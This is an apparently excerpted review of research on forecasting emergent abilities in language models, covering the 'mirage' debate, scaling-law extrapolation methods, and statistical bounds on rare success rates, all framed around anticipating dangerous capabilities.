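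Schaeffer and colleagues next tested BIG-bench, which has 39 preferred metrics. They used a score that compares the total rise in a task's results across model sizes with the typical step from one size to the next, and found possible jumps on at most five of the metrics. Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper on emergence, had also annotated a list of jumps by hand, and these appeared on only four metrics. Two of the four accounted for more than 92% of the jumps on his list: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives a point when the model assigns the right option the highest probability.

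This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics. If 92% of tasks did, about 92% of the jumps would fall under them even if the metrics didn't cause the jumps. A better test is to rescore the same tasks with a different metric. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with the Brier score for multiple-choice tasks on which the scores of Google's LaMDA models had jumped, and the jumps disappeared. They also point out that BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. That makes roughly 88,000 combinations (they put it at about a million), so a few sharp-looking curves should turn up by chance.

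Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose in models that process images, where nobody had reported any. A family of small networks learned to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted the images with an error below a chosen cut-off, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They produced similar jumps in networks that recognise handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a group correctly.

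So a metric can create a jump where the underlying change is gradual. This doesn't show that every jump arose that way, and the paper states that nothing in it should be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less careful in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

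### Finding a smooth metric is easier than predicting a jump

The 2023 paper gives good evidence that smooth metrics exist for many tasks where performance seemed to jump. A forecaster also needs a way to use the smooth metric to predict where the jump will come before any model has made it. Quanta Magazine reported a similar objection from the computer scientist Tianshi Li, who pointed out that the paper doesn't explain how to predict when abrupt improvements will appear, or on which metrics.

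Whether a sudden jump can be predicted matters a great deal for safety. Suppose language models will suddenly become competent at breaking into computers once developers train them with 10²⁸ operations. That would be alarming, but people could prepare if they knew the figure. The same jump at an unknown scale would be much worse. A commenter on an online forum made this comparison in defence of the 2023 paper, arguing that a smooth metric could let people predict a jump that would otherwise surprise them.

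Others in that discussion replied that anyone who already knows where a jump occurred can find a transformation that straightens the curve. Such a transformation exists for any steadily rising curve, so finding one doesn't help predict where the next jump will be. The paper's defender answered that partial credit for nearly correct answers is a natural idea, and said they expected edit distance and the Brier score to keep showing smooth progress on most new benchmarks. New benchmarks are a fair test of whether the metrics were chosen to fit the old jumps. Even if the metrics pass, a forecaster still has to convert the smooth score into a success rate.

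This conversion magnifies errors. Suppose the trend in smaller models suggests that the next one will get each token right 95% of the time, give or take three points. On a ten-token answer, the forecast exact-match rate runs from 43% to 82%, which is still useful. On a 100-token answer, the same per-token forecast gives a range of 0.02% to 13%, so the model might almost never succeed, or it might succeed often enough that an attacker could use it by trying a few dozen times.

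### The dispute under the 2022 post

People argued about this in the comments on the 2022 forum post about the sharp left turn, months before the mirage paper appeared. The post's plots showed accuracy jumping while log-likelihood rose smoothly. A sceptical commenter asked at what perplexity each task should jump, and why the plots didn't instead show that nobody could predict accuracy from log-likelihood.

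A second commenter, not the post's author, argued in defence that the smooth curves were good evidence that the models were changing gradually underneath, and that the abruptness came from the behaviour or the evaluation. The commenter added that predicting where a jump would occur also requires knowing how the task defines success, how long the answers are and how much the model's raw scores vary. For instance, if success requires several steps in a row, the score should rise fast once the model is reliable enough at each step.

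The same commenter proposed an experiment to settle the matter. Someone who hasn't seen the large models' results would get the definition of success and the small models' probabilities on each question, then try to predict how the large models did. The commenter expected this to work, but conceded that the post had only given evidence that people "may be able to predict" jumps, and that nobody had yet carefully shown that they can.

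One of the sceptic's two objections was that comparing a smooth curve with an abrupt one doesn't show which of them reflects what is happening inside the model. The defender answered that when accuracy and log-likelihood improve on the same questions, they most likely improve for the same reason. This seems right as a default, but it's a guess about causes that the curves can't confirm.

The other objection was that the post left out the tasks on which scores had stayed flat. The sceptic suggested that if someone shuffled all the smooth curves, perhaps nobody could match them to the jumps. Nobody in the thread answered this, and the proposed experiment would address it only if it included tasks on which scores never jumped. Otherwise, a forecaster could do very well by predicting a jump on every task.

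The sceptic also gave an example in which only the prompt changed, not the scale of the model or the scoring. On a BIG-bench task called Web of Lies, Google's PaLM models scored about 50%, the level of guessing, at every size. When the prompt had them write out their reasoning first, scores rose from about 45% in the smallest model to nearly 100% in the largest. Scores can therefore stay flat as models grow because the prompt is poor.

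### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

Two groups of researchers have found jumps that remain even with a continuous score, which suggests that thresholded metrics don't cause all of them.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained the same model many times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting parameters and the order of its training data. Most scaling studies skip this because of the cost. In one experiment, the team trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one with high accuracy and one with low, with few in between. A researcher who trained one network per size might see a sudden jump or a steady climb, depending on the seeds.

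Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact match was creating the two groups by rescoring the networks by the highest loss on any token of the answer. This score is a continuous counterpart of exact match, since one very improbable token is enough to make an answer fail. The two groups still appeared under the new score.

They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5, an open language model with half a billion parameters. They reset two of its final layers to random values and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from history to law. When MMLU made up 5% of the text, most of the 80 models scored near zero because they didn't produce valid answers. At 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 were around or above the guessing level. The log-likelihoods at the 10%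 setting also formed two groups, and a statistical test gave strong evidence against a single group (p < 0.001). But the distribution of the 80 models' losses on the training text had a single smooth peak.

A third experiment tested whether networks learned a rule of English grammar. Turning "the dog that can swim has barked" into a question requires moving "has" to the front and leaving "can" where it is. All the training questions fitted both the correct rule and a simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary verb. Most of the six-layer networks learned the correct rule and got 100% on sentences that distinguish the two, but some learned the simpler rule and got 0%. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%, which means they applied neither rule consistently.

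These results count against the strong version of the mirage argument, since an individual network can have an ability or lack it, with little in between. They are also somewhat encouraging for forecasters. In the addition experiment, the typical network's performance jumped, but once the networks had a minimum number of layers, the proportion of seeds that succeeded rose gradually with size. A developer trains a flagship model once or a few times, so a forecast for a task like this should be a probability that the training run will produce a model with the ability. All the models were tiny by current standards, though, and the split on MMLU was largely about learning to answer in the right format. It is unknown whether a dangerous ability in a leading model would depend on the seed in this way.

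In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared them by pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss did about equally well on twelve benchmarks, regardless of their size or the amount of text they were trained on. On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve.

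Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The right answer's share of the probability stayed at about a quarter until the loss fell to the same level, 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 0.25. A model that puts half its probability on an option picked at random and spreads the rest evenly has an average Brier score of 0.83. It can improve to 0.75 by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the questions. This may explain some of the smooth improvement in LaMDA's Brier scores, which is one of the better pieces of evidence for the mirage argument.

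Du and colleagues didn't plot the log-likelihood of the right answer, which might have risen before the threshold. They also didn't try continuous metrics on the mathematics problems, where exact match on a multi-step answer is the kind of score that creates jumps. Not having learned to answer with a letter can't fully explain the small models' results on the two exams, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues think the exams are simply harder.

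A loss threshold is useful for forecasting once somebody has found it. A developer using the same training text could predict from the loss alone when a new model would start to do better than guessing on MMLU. But the value of 2.2 applies only to that mixture of text and that tokenizer, and the researchers found it by training models that crossed it. Results from the models with losses above 2.2 gave no indication of where the threshold was.

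### Changes that the overall loss does not show

The sceptic who commented on the 2022 post also argued that researchers already knew of abrupt changes inside networks that barely showed up in the loss. Three examples of different kinds came up in the discussion.

The best-known sudden jump in language models is the induction bump. Over a short stretch of training, a model learns to continue a pattern by looking for an earlier occurrence in the same text. If the surname "Kowalczyk" has appeared once, the model can complete it the next time after seeing only "Kowal". Researchers at Anthropic found that the parts of the network responsible for this ability develop quickly, and that the overall loss curve shows only a small bump when they do.

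Averaging can hide sudden changes in ability. Suppose that one token in a million depends on a certain ability, and that the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0.1 when the model acquires it. The average loss then falls by only 0.0000049, too little to notice, and thousands of such changes at different times would add up to a smooth curve. But this problem affects only the overall loss. As the defender of smooth curves pointed out, the induction bump shows up clearly on the tokens it concerns, and the BIG-bench log-likelihoods came from the same questions as the accuracy scores.

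The sudden jump in parity learning is harder to attribute to scoring. The network sees a string of zeros and ones and has to work out whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even, without being told which positions count. If three positions count and the network has found two of them, the third still makes odd and even equally likely, so the network can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half, the same as if it had found none. The log-likelihood of the right answer stays flat until the network uses all three positions, and even a forecaster who tracked it on exactly the right task would get no warning.

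In grokking, a small network first memorises its training examples and much later starts to get new ones right. The usual tasks are simple, such as addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) discusses grokking alongside the mirage argument and notes that accuracy jumps far later on test examples than on training examples. The training loss doesn't help predict the jump in test accuracy, because it's already close to zero by then.

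All three changes happened during the training of a single network, whereas forecasters worry about jumps from one model size to the next. The three cases still show that learning can be abrupt even when the loss curve is smooth.

A good reply is that even here the change may be gradual. The defender pointed to measurements of networks learning parities, in which something inside the network changed steadily while the loss stayed flat. A commenter who had studied grokking expected abrupt changes to be important in general. The defender replied that observers might be able to watch an ability form if they knew what to look for, and that when a new ability surprises people, it is probably because they didn't know what to measure.

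That is probably true, but it helps a forecaster less than it seems to. Researchers knew what to measure in these small networks because they had worked out how the trained network solved a simple task. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model would plan an intrusion, and there may be no single mechanism to find. The defender also admitted that researchers had confirmed gradual internal progress in only a few cases and couldn't say whether it always exists.

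It's also unclear how closely dangerous abilities resemble parity. On most written tasks, partial knowledge raises the probability a model gives to the correct answer. For example, a model that knows which program a server runs but not how to exploit it will give somewhat more probability to the right commands than a model that knows neither. The defender guessed that deception would develop more smoothly than the BIG-bench abilities because it combines many smaller abilities. If so, parity is an extreme case, but it still shows that a flat log-likelihood can't prove an ability is far away.

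### What each kind of score is good for

Continuous scores are better for following a trend because they can change while exact match stays at zero. A model that knows nothing can still improve its Brier score, so a forecaster should check that the chosen score doesn't allow this.

Thresholded scores are the right way to measure whether a model can do harm today. An attack program with one wrong token may not run, even if its tokens are good on average. One forum commenter remarked that people might be fine if an AI could design 90% of a pathogen, and dead if it could design all of it. Developers therefore have to test the model on the complete task, with enough attempts to detect a low success rate.

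The cut-off should depend on who is using the model. A beginner needs a program that works as written, so exact success is the right standard. An experienced attacker can fix a program with one or two mistakes, so for that user the model becomes dangerous earlier, while it still scores zero on a test that requires a perfect answer.

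## Extrapolating from small models to large ones

A continuous score can show that models are improving, but a forecaster needs to know what success rate a planned model will reach. The usual method fits two curves to the results of small models. The first relates a model's scale to the likelihood it assigns to the right answer, and the second relates that likelihood to the success rate. The forecaster extends the first curve to the planned model's scale to predict its likelihood, then extends the second to that likelihood to predict its success rate.

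### The procedure

1. Choose a family of models that share a design and a mixture of training text, and that differ only in size and amount of training. If the mixture changes too, nobody can tell whether scale or data moved the scores.
2. Measure the log-likelihood of the right answers in every model, and fit a curve that gives it from the model's scale.
3. Measure the success rate of the same models, and fit a curve that gives it from the log-likelihood.
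4. Extend the first curve to the planned model's scale, then use the second to convert the predicted log-likelihood into a success rate.
5. Back-test the method by hiding the largest models, repeating the fits on the smaller ones, and comparing the forecasts with what the hidden models did.
6. Report the forecast with an error range taken from back-tests over a similar distance. A method that works at ten times the compute may still fail at a thousand times.

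### Predicting a 7B and a 13B model

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested this procedure on OLMo 2, an open family of language models. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models to predict the performance of two larger ones, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens of text and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. The ladder had four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on four amounts of text, from 20 tokens per parameter (a common rule for using compute efficiently) to ten times that. The whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute of the two larger models together. The 13B model took about 200 times the compute of the most compute-intensive model on the ladder.

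The first curve gives the loss on the right answer, which is its negative log-likelihood per byte, from the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Adding parameters shrinks the first term and adding text shrinks the second, but neither can bring the sum below E. Bhagia and colleagues fitted the five constants separately for each task, using the 16 finished models.

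The second curve is S-shaped:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(loss − L₀)))

Here b is the accuracy of a very weak model, a is the height of the rise, L₀ is the loss halfway up, and k sets the steepness. To fit this curve they used about 1,400 saved copies of the ladder models from different points in training. These are their forecasts and the large models' actual scores, in percent:

| Task | 7B forecast | 7B actual | 13B forecast | 13B actual |
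|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
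| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

The average error was 3.8 points for the 7B model and 4.2 for the 13B model. On the first four tasks, the forecasts were within about two points. On the two ARC tasks, they were 8 to 11 points too low because the first curve overestimated the loss, the second underestimated the accuracy for a given loss, and these errors compounded.

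Every forecast that missed by more than four points was too low. Underestimates are the more dangerous error when forecasting harmful abilities, but eight tasks are too few to show that the method generally underestimates.

The test was also easier than forecasting a dangerous ability would be. Bhagia and colleagues left out two other tasks because the ladder models' scores on them did not rise steadily with scale. They counted the option with the lowest loss per byte as a model's answer, since models can't reliably answer with a letter until they have several billion parameters. On most of the tasks, the small models already did better than guessing.

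### When no small model has succeeded

Fitting the second curve, which converts loss to accuracy, requires some models that score above chance. Suppose that small models with losses between 1.5 and 1.1 all score about 25% on a four-choice test. An S-curve with its midpoint at a loss of 0.8 fits these results, and so does one with its midpoint at 0.5. With the same steepness (k = −20), neither rises above 25.2% in that range. But for a model with a loss of 0.7, the curve with its midpoint at 0.8 gives an accuracy of 91%, and the other gives 26%.

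Bhagia and colleagues add an artificial data point with zero loss and perfect accuracy, which steadies the fit when the data are noisy and the ladder models have barely started to succeed. But both curves in the example pass through that point, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

For the abilities they most want to predict, forecasters can extrapolate the probability of the right answer, but they have no data for turning that probability into a success rate. One solution is to sample so many attempts that rare successes appear, as the PassUntil method does. Other methods change the model, the questions or the text whose likelihood is measured.

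### Forecasting from a reference solution

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested forecasts on tasks that require the model to write something, as most dangerous tasks do. It used eight Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and up to eight copies of each saved at different points in training. The models attempted 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. They made enough attempts to estimate pass@k for k up to 10,000.

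They compared three formulas. One predicts the pass rate from training compute C:

−log(pass@k) = E + A/C^α

Another has separate terms for parameters and tokens, like Bhagia and colleagues' first curve. The gold-reference formula uses G, the average probability that the model gives to the written solutions supplied with the problems:

−log(pass@k) = ξ + K × (−log G)^κ

The constants ξ, K and κ take different values for each k. As G rises towards one, the second term shrinks and the pass rate rises. The formula averages probabilities rather than their logarithms, so G depends mostly on the solutions to which the model gives the highest probabilities. If one solution has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and another has 10⁻⁴⁰, making the second a billion times as probable leaves G practically unchanged. A model could therefore make a lot of progress on the hardest problems while G barely changes.

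In the back-test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to predict the performance of the fully trained 12B model, which had used about 2.2 × 10²² operations. They fitted each formula only to models that had used less compute, then repeated the fit with a lower compute limit. The constants in the two rival formulas settled only when the fit included models within a factor of about 30 to 300 of the target's compute. On GSM8K, the constants in the gold-reference formula were already close to their final values when the most compute used by any model in the fit was about 100,000 times less than the target's.

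The gold-reference formula's predictions were only about as accurate as the other two, slightly better when k was small and slightly worse when k was large. Its stable constants are therefore a weaker argument for long-range forecasts from likelihood than they seem. They mean that the fitted curve changes little as larger models are added to the fit, but the target can still lie some way off the curve.

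The formulas also differ in when their inputs are available. A developer can calculate a planned model's compute before training it, but can't measure its gold likelihood, G, until the model exists. A real forecast would have to extrapolate G first, and any error in G would carry over to the predicted pass rate.

Stability was also weaker on MATH, the harder benchmark. The exponent κ settled over only about two orders of magnitude there, while the compute formula's exponent settled over three. Schaeffer and colleagues do not know why. They also find it unclear why the probability of one particular solution follows the pass rate so closely, when a problem may have an enormous number of valid solutions.

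At its best, the compute formula had a relative error of about 10% for k of 1 or 100. This error is in the negative logarithm of the pass rate, so it has a proportionally larger effect on low pass rates. A 10% error puts the forecast between about 47% and 54% when the true rate is 50%, and between about 1.4% and 3.0% when the true rate is 2%.

The fitted constants also show the danger of applying such a formula to models unlike those it was fitted to. For single attempts on GSM8K, the compute formula had a floor E of about 2. With natural logarithms, this means that pass@1 would never exceed about 14%, however much compute the developer used. Today's leading models solve nearly all of these problems. The formula doesn't apply to them, because they have different training data and much more post-training than Pythia, but a forecaster who had treated it as a law for all language models would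 have been badly wrong.

### Bringing the threshold forward by fine-tuning

Of the methods for models that are still at chance, fine-tuning comes closest to answering the forecaster's question, because it can be used to predict when models will start to succeed. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that models fine-tuned on examples of a task began to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss, and so earlier in pretraining. Fine-tuning on more examples moved the threshold to a still higher loss.

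One method models accuracy with a bent line that stays flat at the level of guessing until the loss falls to a threshold E, and then rises. Researchers fine-tune copies of a small model on different numbers of examples and fit a formula for how E depends on that number. Extending the formula down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt predicts the threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

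As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose models start to succeed at a loss of 2.1 after fine-tuning on 4,000 examples, at 2.0 after 1,000 and at 1.9 after 250. Each fourfold cut in examples lowers the loss threshold by 0.1. Going from 250 examples to a prompt with four takes about three more fourfold cuts, so a model given only that prompt, without fine-tuning, should start to succeed at a loss of about 1.6. A scaling law for the loss then gives the compute needed to reach that level.

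Snell and colleagues fitted the formula on saved copies of OpenLLaMA 3B and checked it against the 7B and 13B models from the same family. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 units of loss of the true one. They then removed the better copies of the 3B model to see how early they could have made the prediction. The models they needed had used less compute than the first model to cross the threshold: 4.3 times less on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA (a test of whether sentences are grammatical) and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding scores covered a factor of 1,000 in compute, but it started from models that could already solve some of the problems.

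An error of 0.1 in the loss can also be a large error in scale. Snell and colleagues applied the method to APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which the three Llama 2 models solved less than 0.2% of problems. They predicted a threshold about 0.15 below the loss of the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and converted that threshold to roughly 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. At that scale, a difference of 0.15 in the loss corresponds to more than a fourfold increase in parameters. They had no larger Llama 2 model to check the prediction against.

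The method needs worked examples of the task, and if the task is dangerous, these may be hazardous to write and store. The method may also work less well on long tasks, because Snell and colleagues expect fine-tuning to help less when an agent has to combine many skills. Still, if a fine-tuned copy of today's model succeeds, that is important in itself, because anyone with the model's files and similar examples could fine-tune it the same way.

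### Separating easy questions from hard ones

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for changes in performance that a flat average would hide. They tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions by how much probability the weaker models gave to the right answer. On the hardest questions, performance got worse with scale before it got better. On the easiest, it improved, then got worse, then improved again. The two trends roughly cancelled out in the range where overall accuracy was flat.

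One of the hard questions is about the direction in which heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. The weaker models gave an average probability of 0.18 to the right answer and 0.29 to the answer that would be right without the "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but misses the negation does worse on this question than one that has learned none.

To make a forecast, Wu and Lo split the questions into three groups by difficulty, fit separate curves to the easiest and hardest groups, and average the two. They then convert the result into accuracy with a straight line fitted to the weaker models. On MMLU, this method predicted the rise, while an ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models did not. They also tested it on arithmetic problems and questions about Persian.

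Wu and Lo made these forecasts after seeing the full results, which they used to set by hand the point at which accuracy began to rise sharply. They then forecast from only the models below that point. They also chose the shape of each curve after seeing the pattern. For the hard questions they fitted a parabola that opens upwards, which will eventually rise even if the models' performance doesn't improve.

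Part of the pattern may come from how the questions were sorted. One question in the easiest group asks what share of Americans favoured the Social Security Act in 1935. The weaker models assigned an average probability of 0.44 to the right option, 90%, perhaps only because it was the largest number. If some questions count as easy because weak models guessed well, results on them will tend to fall as models stop guessing in the same way. A fair test of the method would sort the questions using one set of models, fit the curves on another, and include tasks on which accuracy never rose sharply.

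### Measuring likelihood on a stronger model's reasoning

Small models often assign low probability to a benchmark's official solutions because the solutions are terse or oddly formatted. A method called rBridge instead measures the probability a small model assigns to a stronger model's written reasoning. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, give more weight to the tokens to which the stronger model gave the highest probability. This is meant to make line breaks and numbering count less than the steps of the argument.

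They compared a 1B model with 13B and 32B models after equal amounts of training, every 250 billion tokens up to 3.75 trillion. The benchmarks covered mathematics, science, common sense and programming. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the small model's accuracy drifted down while the large models' accuracy rose. The table gives the average results for predicting the 13B model on six benchmarks. Fit is measured by R², which is 1 when the curve passes through every point.

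| Measure taken on the 1B model | Fit (R²) | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Its own success rate | 0.30 | 3.7 |
| Its success rate after fine-tuning | 0.29 | 5.1 |
| Loss on the benchmark's own solutions | 0.49 | 5.2 |
| Loss on a stronger model's reasoning | 0.87 | 1.5 |
| The same with weighted tokens (rBridge) | 0.87 | 1.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the choice of text, and the weighting added little. The poor result for fine-tuning doesn't contradict Snell and colleagues, because Koh and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's score directly and did not extrapolate a threshold.

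The errors look small, but Koh and colleagues fitted the curve on the large model's own results and tested it on other points from the same training run. A forecaster can't do this before the large model exists. Both models also improved during training, so any two measures that rose steadily would have matched well.

In a stricter test, Koh and colleagues applied curves fitted on one collection of training text to models trained on another. They used only the 1B model trained on the second collection to predict the accuracy of the 7B model trained on it. Their predictions were off by at most 1.4 points on four benchmarks, but on CommonsenseQA they predicted 54.3% and the model scored 44.6%. Even here, someone had to train one large model before the method could predict the next one's accuracy.

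Patel and colleagues' proxy metrics, which combine several measures taken along a reference solution, can also be extrapolated. The researchers used saved copies of OLMo-3-7B from the first 80,000 steps of training to predict its accuracy at step 1.4 million, which took about 18 times the compute. Across ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the typical error was 2.4 points for forecasts from the proxy metrics, 5.9 for forecasts from the loss on web text, and 5.5 for forecasts from compute alone. However, the proxy forecast was the best on only five of the ten benchmarks, and on OpenBookQA it missed by 6.9 points while the compute forecast was almost exact.

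This is a fair forecast in one respect, because the curves used only early results. But it follows a single model through its training, and Patel and colleagues leave open whether the same curves hold across model sizes. They also tried rBridge on their 18 reasoning models from different families, and its average rank correlation with benchmark results was 0.33, slightly below the 0.36 for loss on web text. A measure that works well within one family can therefore work poorly across families, and forecasting a rival developer's next model would require comparing models across families.

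### Ranking datasets does not date an ability

DataDecide, the study by Magnusson and colleagues, found that small models' results correctly predict which of two collections of training text is better for a large model about 80% of the time. The study used 25 collections, which form 300 possible pairs, so the predictions were right for about 240 of them. People sometimes cite the study for the claim that small models predict large ones with about 80% accuracy, but the figure applies only to choosing training text.

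A ranking can be correct at almost any level of performance. If the small models favour collection A over collection B, the prediction counts as right whether the large models score 70% and 60% or 6% and 5%, where neither can do the task reliably. The same limitation applies to the 80.8% that Koh and colleagues report for rBridge and the more than 85% that Patel and colleagues report for their best proxy, since both figures come from ranking the same 25 collections.

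### How often tasks scale reliably

These studies tend to use tasks on which someone has already seen orderly progress. According to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, a 2025 paper by Nicholas Lourie and others found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. If that rate applied to dangerous tasks, a forecaster with no further evidence should expect most curves fitted to such tasks to fail.

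The 2026 paper partly defends the use of small models. Lourie and colleagues found that very small models are unusually sensitive to the settings developers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters. They trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters under many combinations of settings, kept the best results at each size, and checked the resulting curves on models with up to 268 million parameters. They could see no scaling law with 4 combinations per size, an imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256.

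Some apparent irregularity in published scaling studies may therefore come from badly tuned small models. The problem shrinks as models grow. The share of random settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Tuning small models thoroughly also takes relatively little compute, since one run with a billion parameters uses as much as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

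The 39% figure still holds, because it concerns success on tasks, while the accurate law found with 256 combinations predicts pretraining loss. Lourie and colleagues think that laws for tasks inherit the tuning problem and make it worse, so better tuning might fix some of the failures, but they did not measure how many. They accept that choosing the metric carefully removes only part of the irregularity.

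Even well-tuned scaling laws became unreliable when extrapolated far beyond the data. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to separate samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales, mainly because estimates of the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited scale, varied greatly. A forecaster can check for this by refitting the curve on different subsets of the models. If the resulting forecasts for the planned model differ, the error range should be at least as wide as the spread between them.

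### The simple forecasts that likelihood has to beat

Measuring likelihoods requires access to the model's probabilities and a set of correct answers, so it is worth doing only if it gives more accurate forecasts than public information does. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods of forecasting from public information, using 38 models and six benchmarks. They fitted each method on older models and tested it on the best of the newer ones. The table gives the typical error in points.

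| Route to the forecast | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the benchmark | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through a general score from other benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Chatbot Arena is a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The general score is the number that best summarises a model's results on many benchmarks. The best forecast used this score and the release date, but not the model's internal probabilities. Some of the test periods were as short as two months, so the forecast errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts several years ahead would be.

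Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Arena ratings to predict agents' scores for January 2026. They forecast 54% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with a simple set-up and 87% with the best tools and prompts. They forecast 55% and 66% respectively on Cybench, a set of computer-security tasks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, about six points below the higher forecast.

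That is a respectable result for a method that uses little more than release dates and a popularity rating. But the gap between the two forecasts is a reason for caution. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Pimpale and colleagues' simple set-up solved about 33% of the problems, while the best public system using the same model solved 62.2%. A likelihood measured on the model alone would be the same in both cases, so it would not reflect this difference.

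Their uncertainty also grew quickly on harder tasks. On RE-Bench, which tests research engineering in machine learning, they expected agents to match the expert baseline around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A likelihood signal that narrowed such an interval would be useful even if the central date stayed the same.

Scores on cheaper tests are another baseline. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) selects sets of about 100 ordinary questions on which a model's scores best predict how it will do as an agent. Song and colleagues tested the method on 14 models and four agent benchmarks, leaving out one model at a time and predicting its score from a formula fitted on the others. The average error was under 4 points, and the method cost less than 1% as much as running the agent benchmarks. But each left-out model already existed, and the formula could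 draw on models from the same period or later. The method therefore estimates the agent score of a model that can already answer the questions. To forecast a later generation's score this way, someone would first have to predict its answers.

The evidence that likelihood improves on these baselines is mixed. Patel and colleagues' proxy cut the error of a compute forecast by 56% on multiple-choice tests within one training run. On written mathematics, Schaeffer and colleagues' gold-reference formula did about as well as compute alone. None of these studies compares a likelihood forecast with a simple one, both made before the larger model's results are known, on a task like breaking into a network. Until someone does, a forecaster should report both forecasts and explain any difference between them.

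## Estimating success rates too low to see in ordinary tests

Most forecasts described so far need either a correct text whose probability evaluators can measure or models that already succeed some of the time. A task like taking over a company's network may have neither. A successful attempt can take thousands of actions, two successful attempts may have little in common, and a weaker model may fail every attempt the evaluator can run. Evaluators must then look for other signs of progress, such as a rare success among very many attempts, how far failed attempts get, or how much expert help the model needs to finish.

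### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, independently of the other attempts. It then fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate, which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An evaluator who sees 100 failures and no successes can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%.

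| Attempts, all failures | Highest plausible success rate (95% confidence) | Chance of seeing no success if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 attempts. A test of 100 attempts will therefore usually show no successes, even though an attacker who can run the same model 1,000 times will probably succeed at least once.

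The bound holds only for the conditions of the test. If the evaluator used a poor prompt or too little computing time, the rate with a better set-up could be far higher. It also matters whether the 100 failures come from one task or from 100 different ones. If a model can always solve 1% of tasks of some kind, a test that tries 100 of them once each will include none of the solvable ones 37% of the time.

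The main problem for forecasters is that very different models can get the same test results. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries and one that succeeds once in a billion will both usually fail all of 100 attempts, although the first may be much closer to succeeding reliably.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

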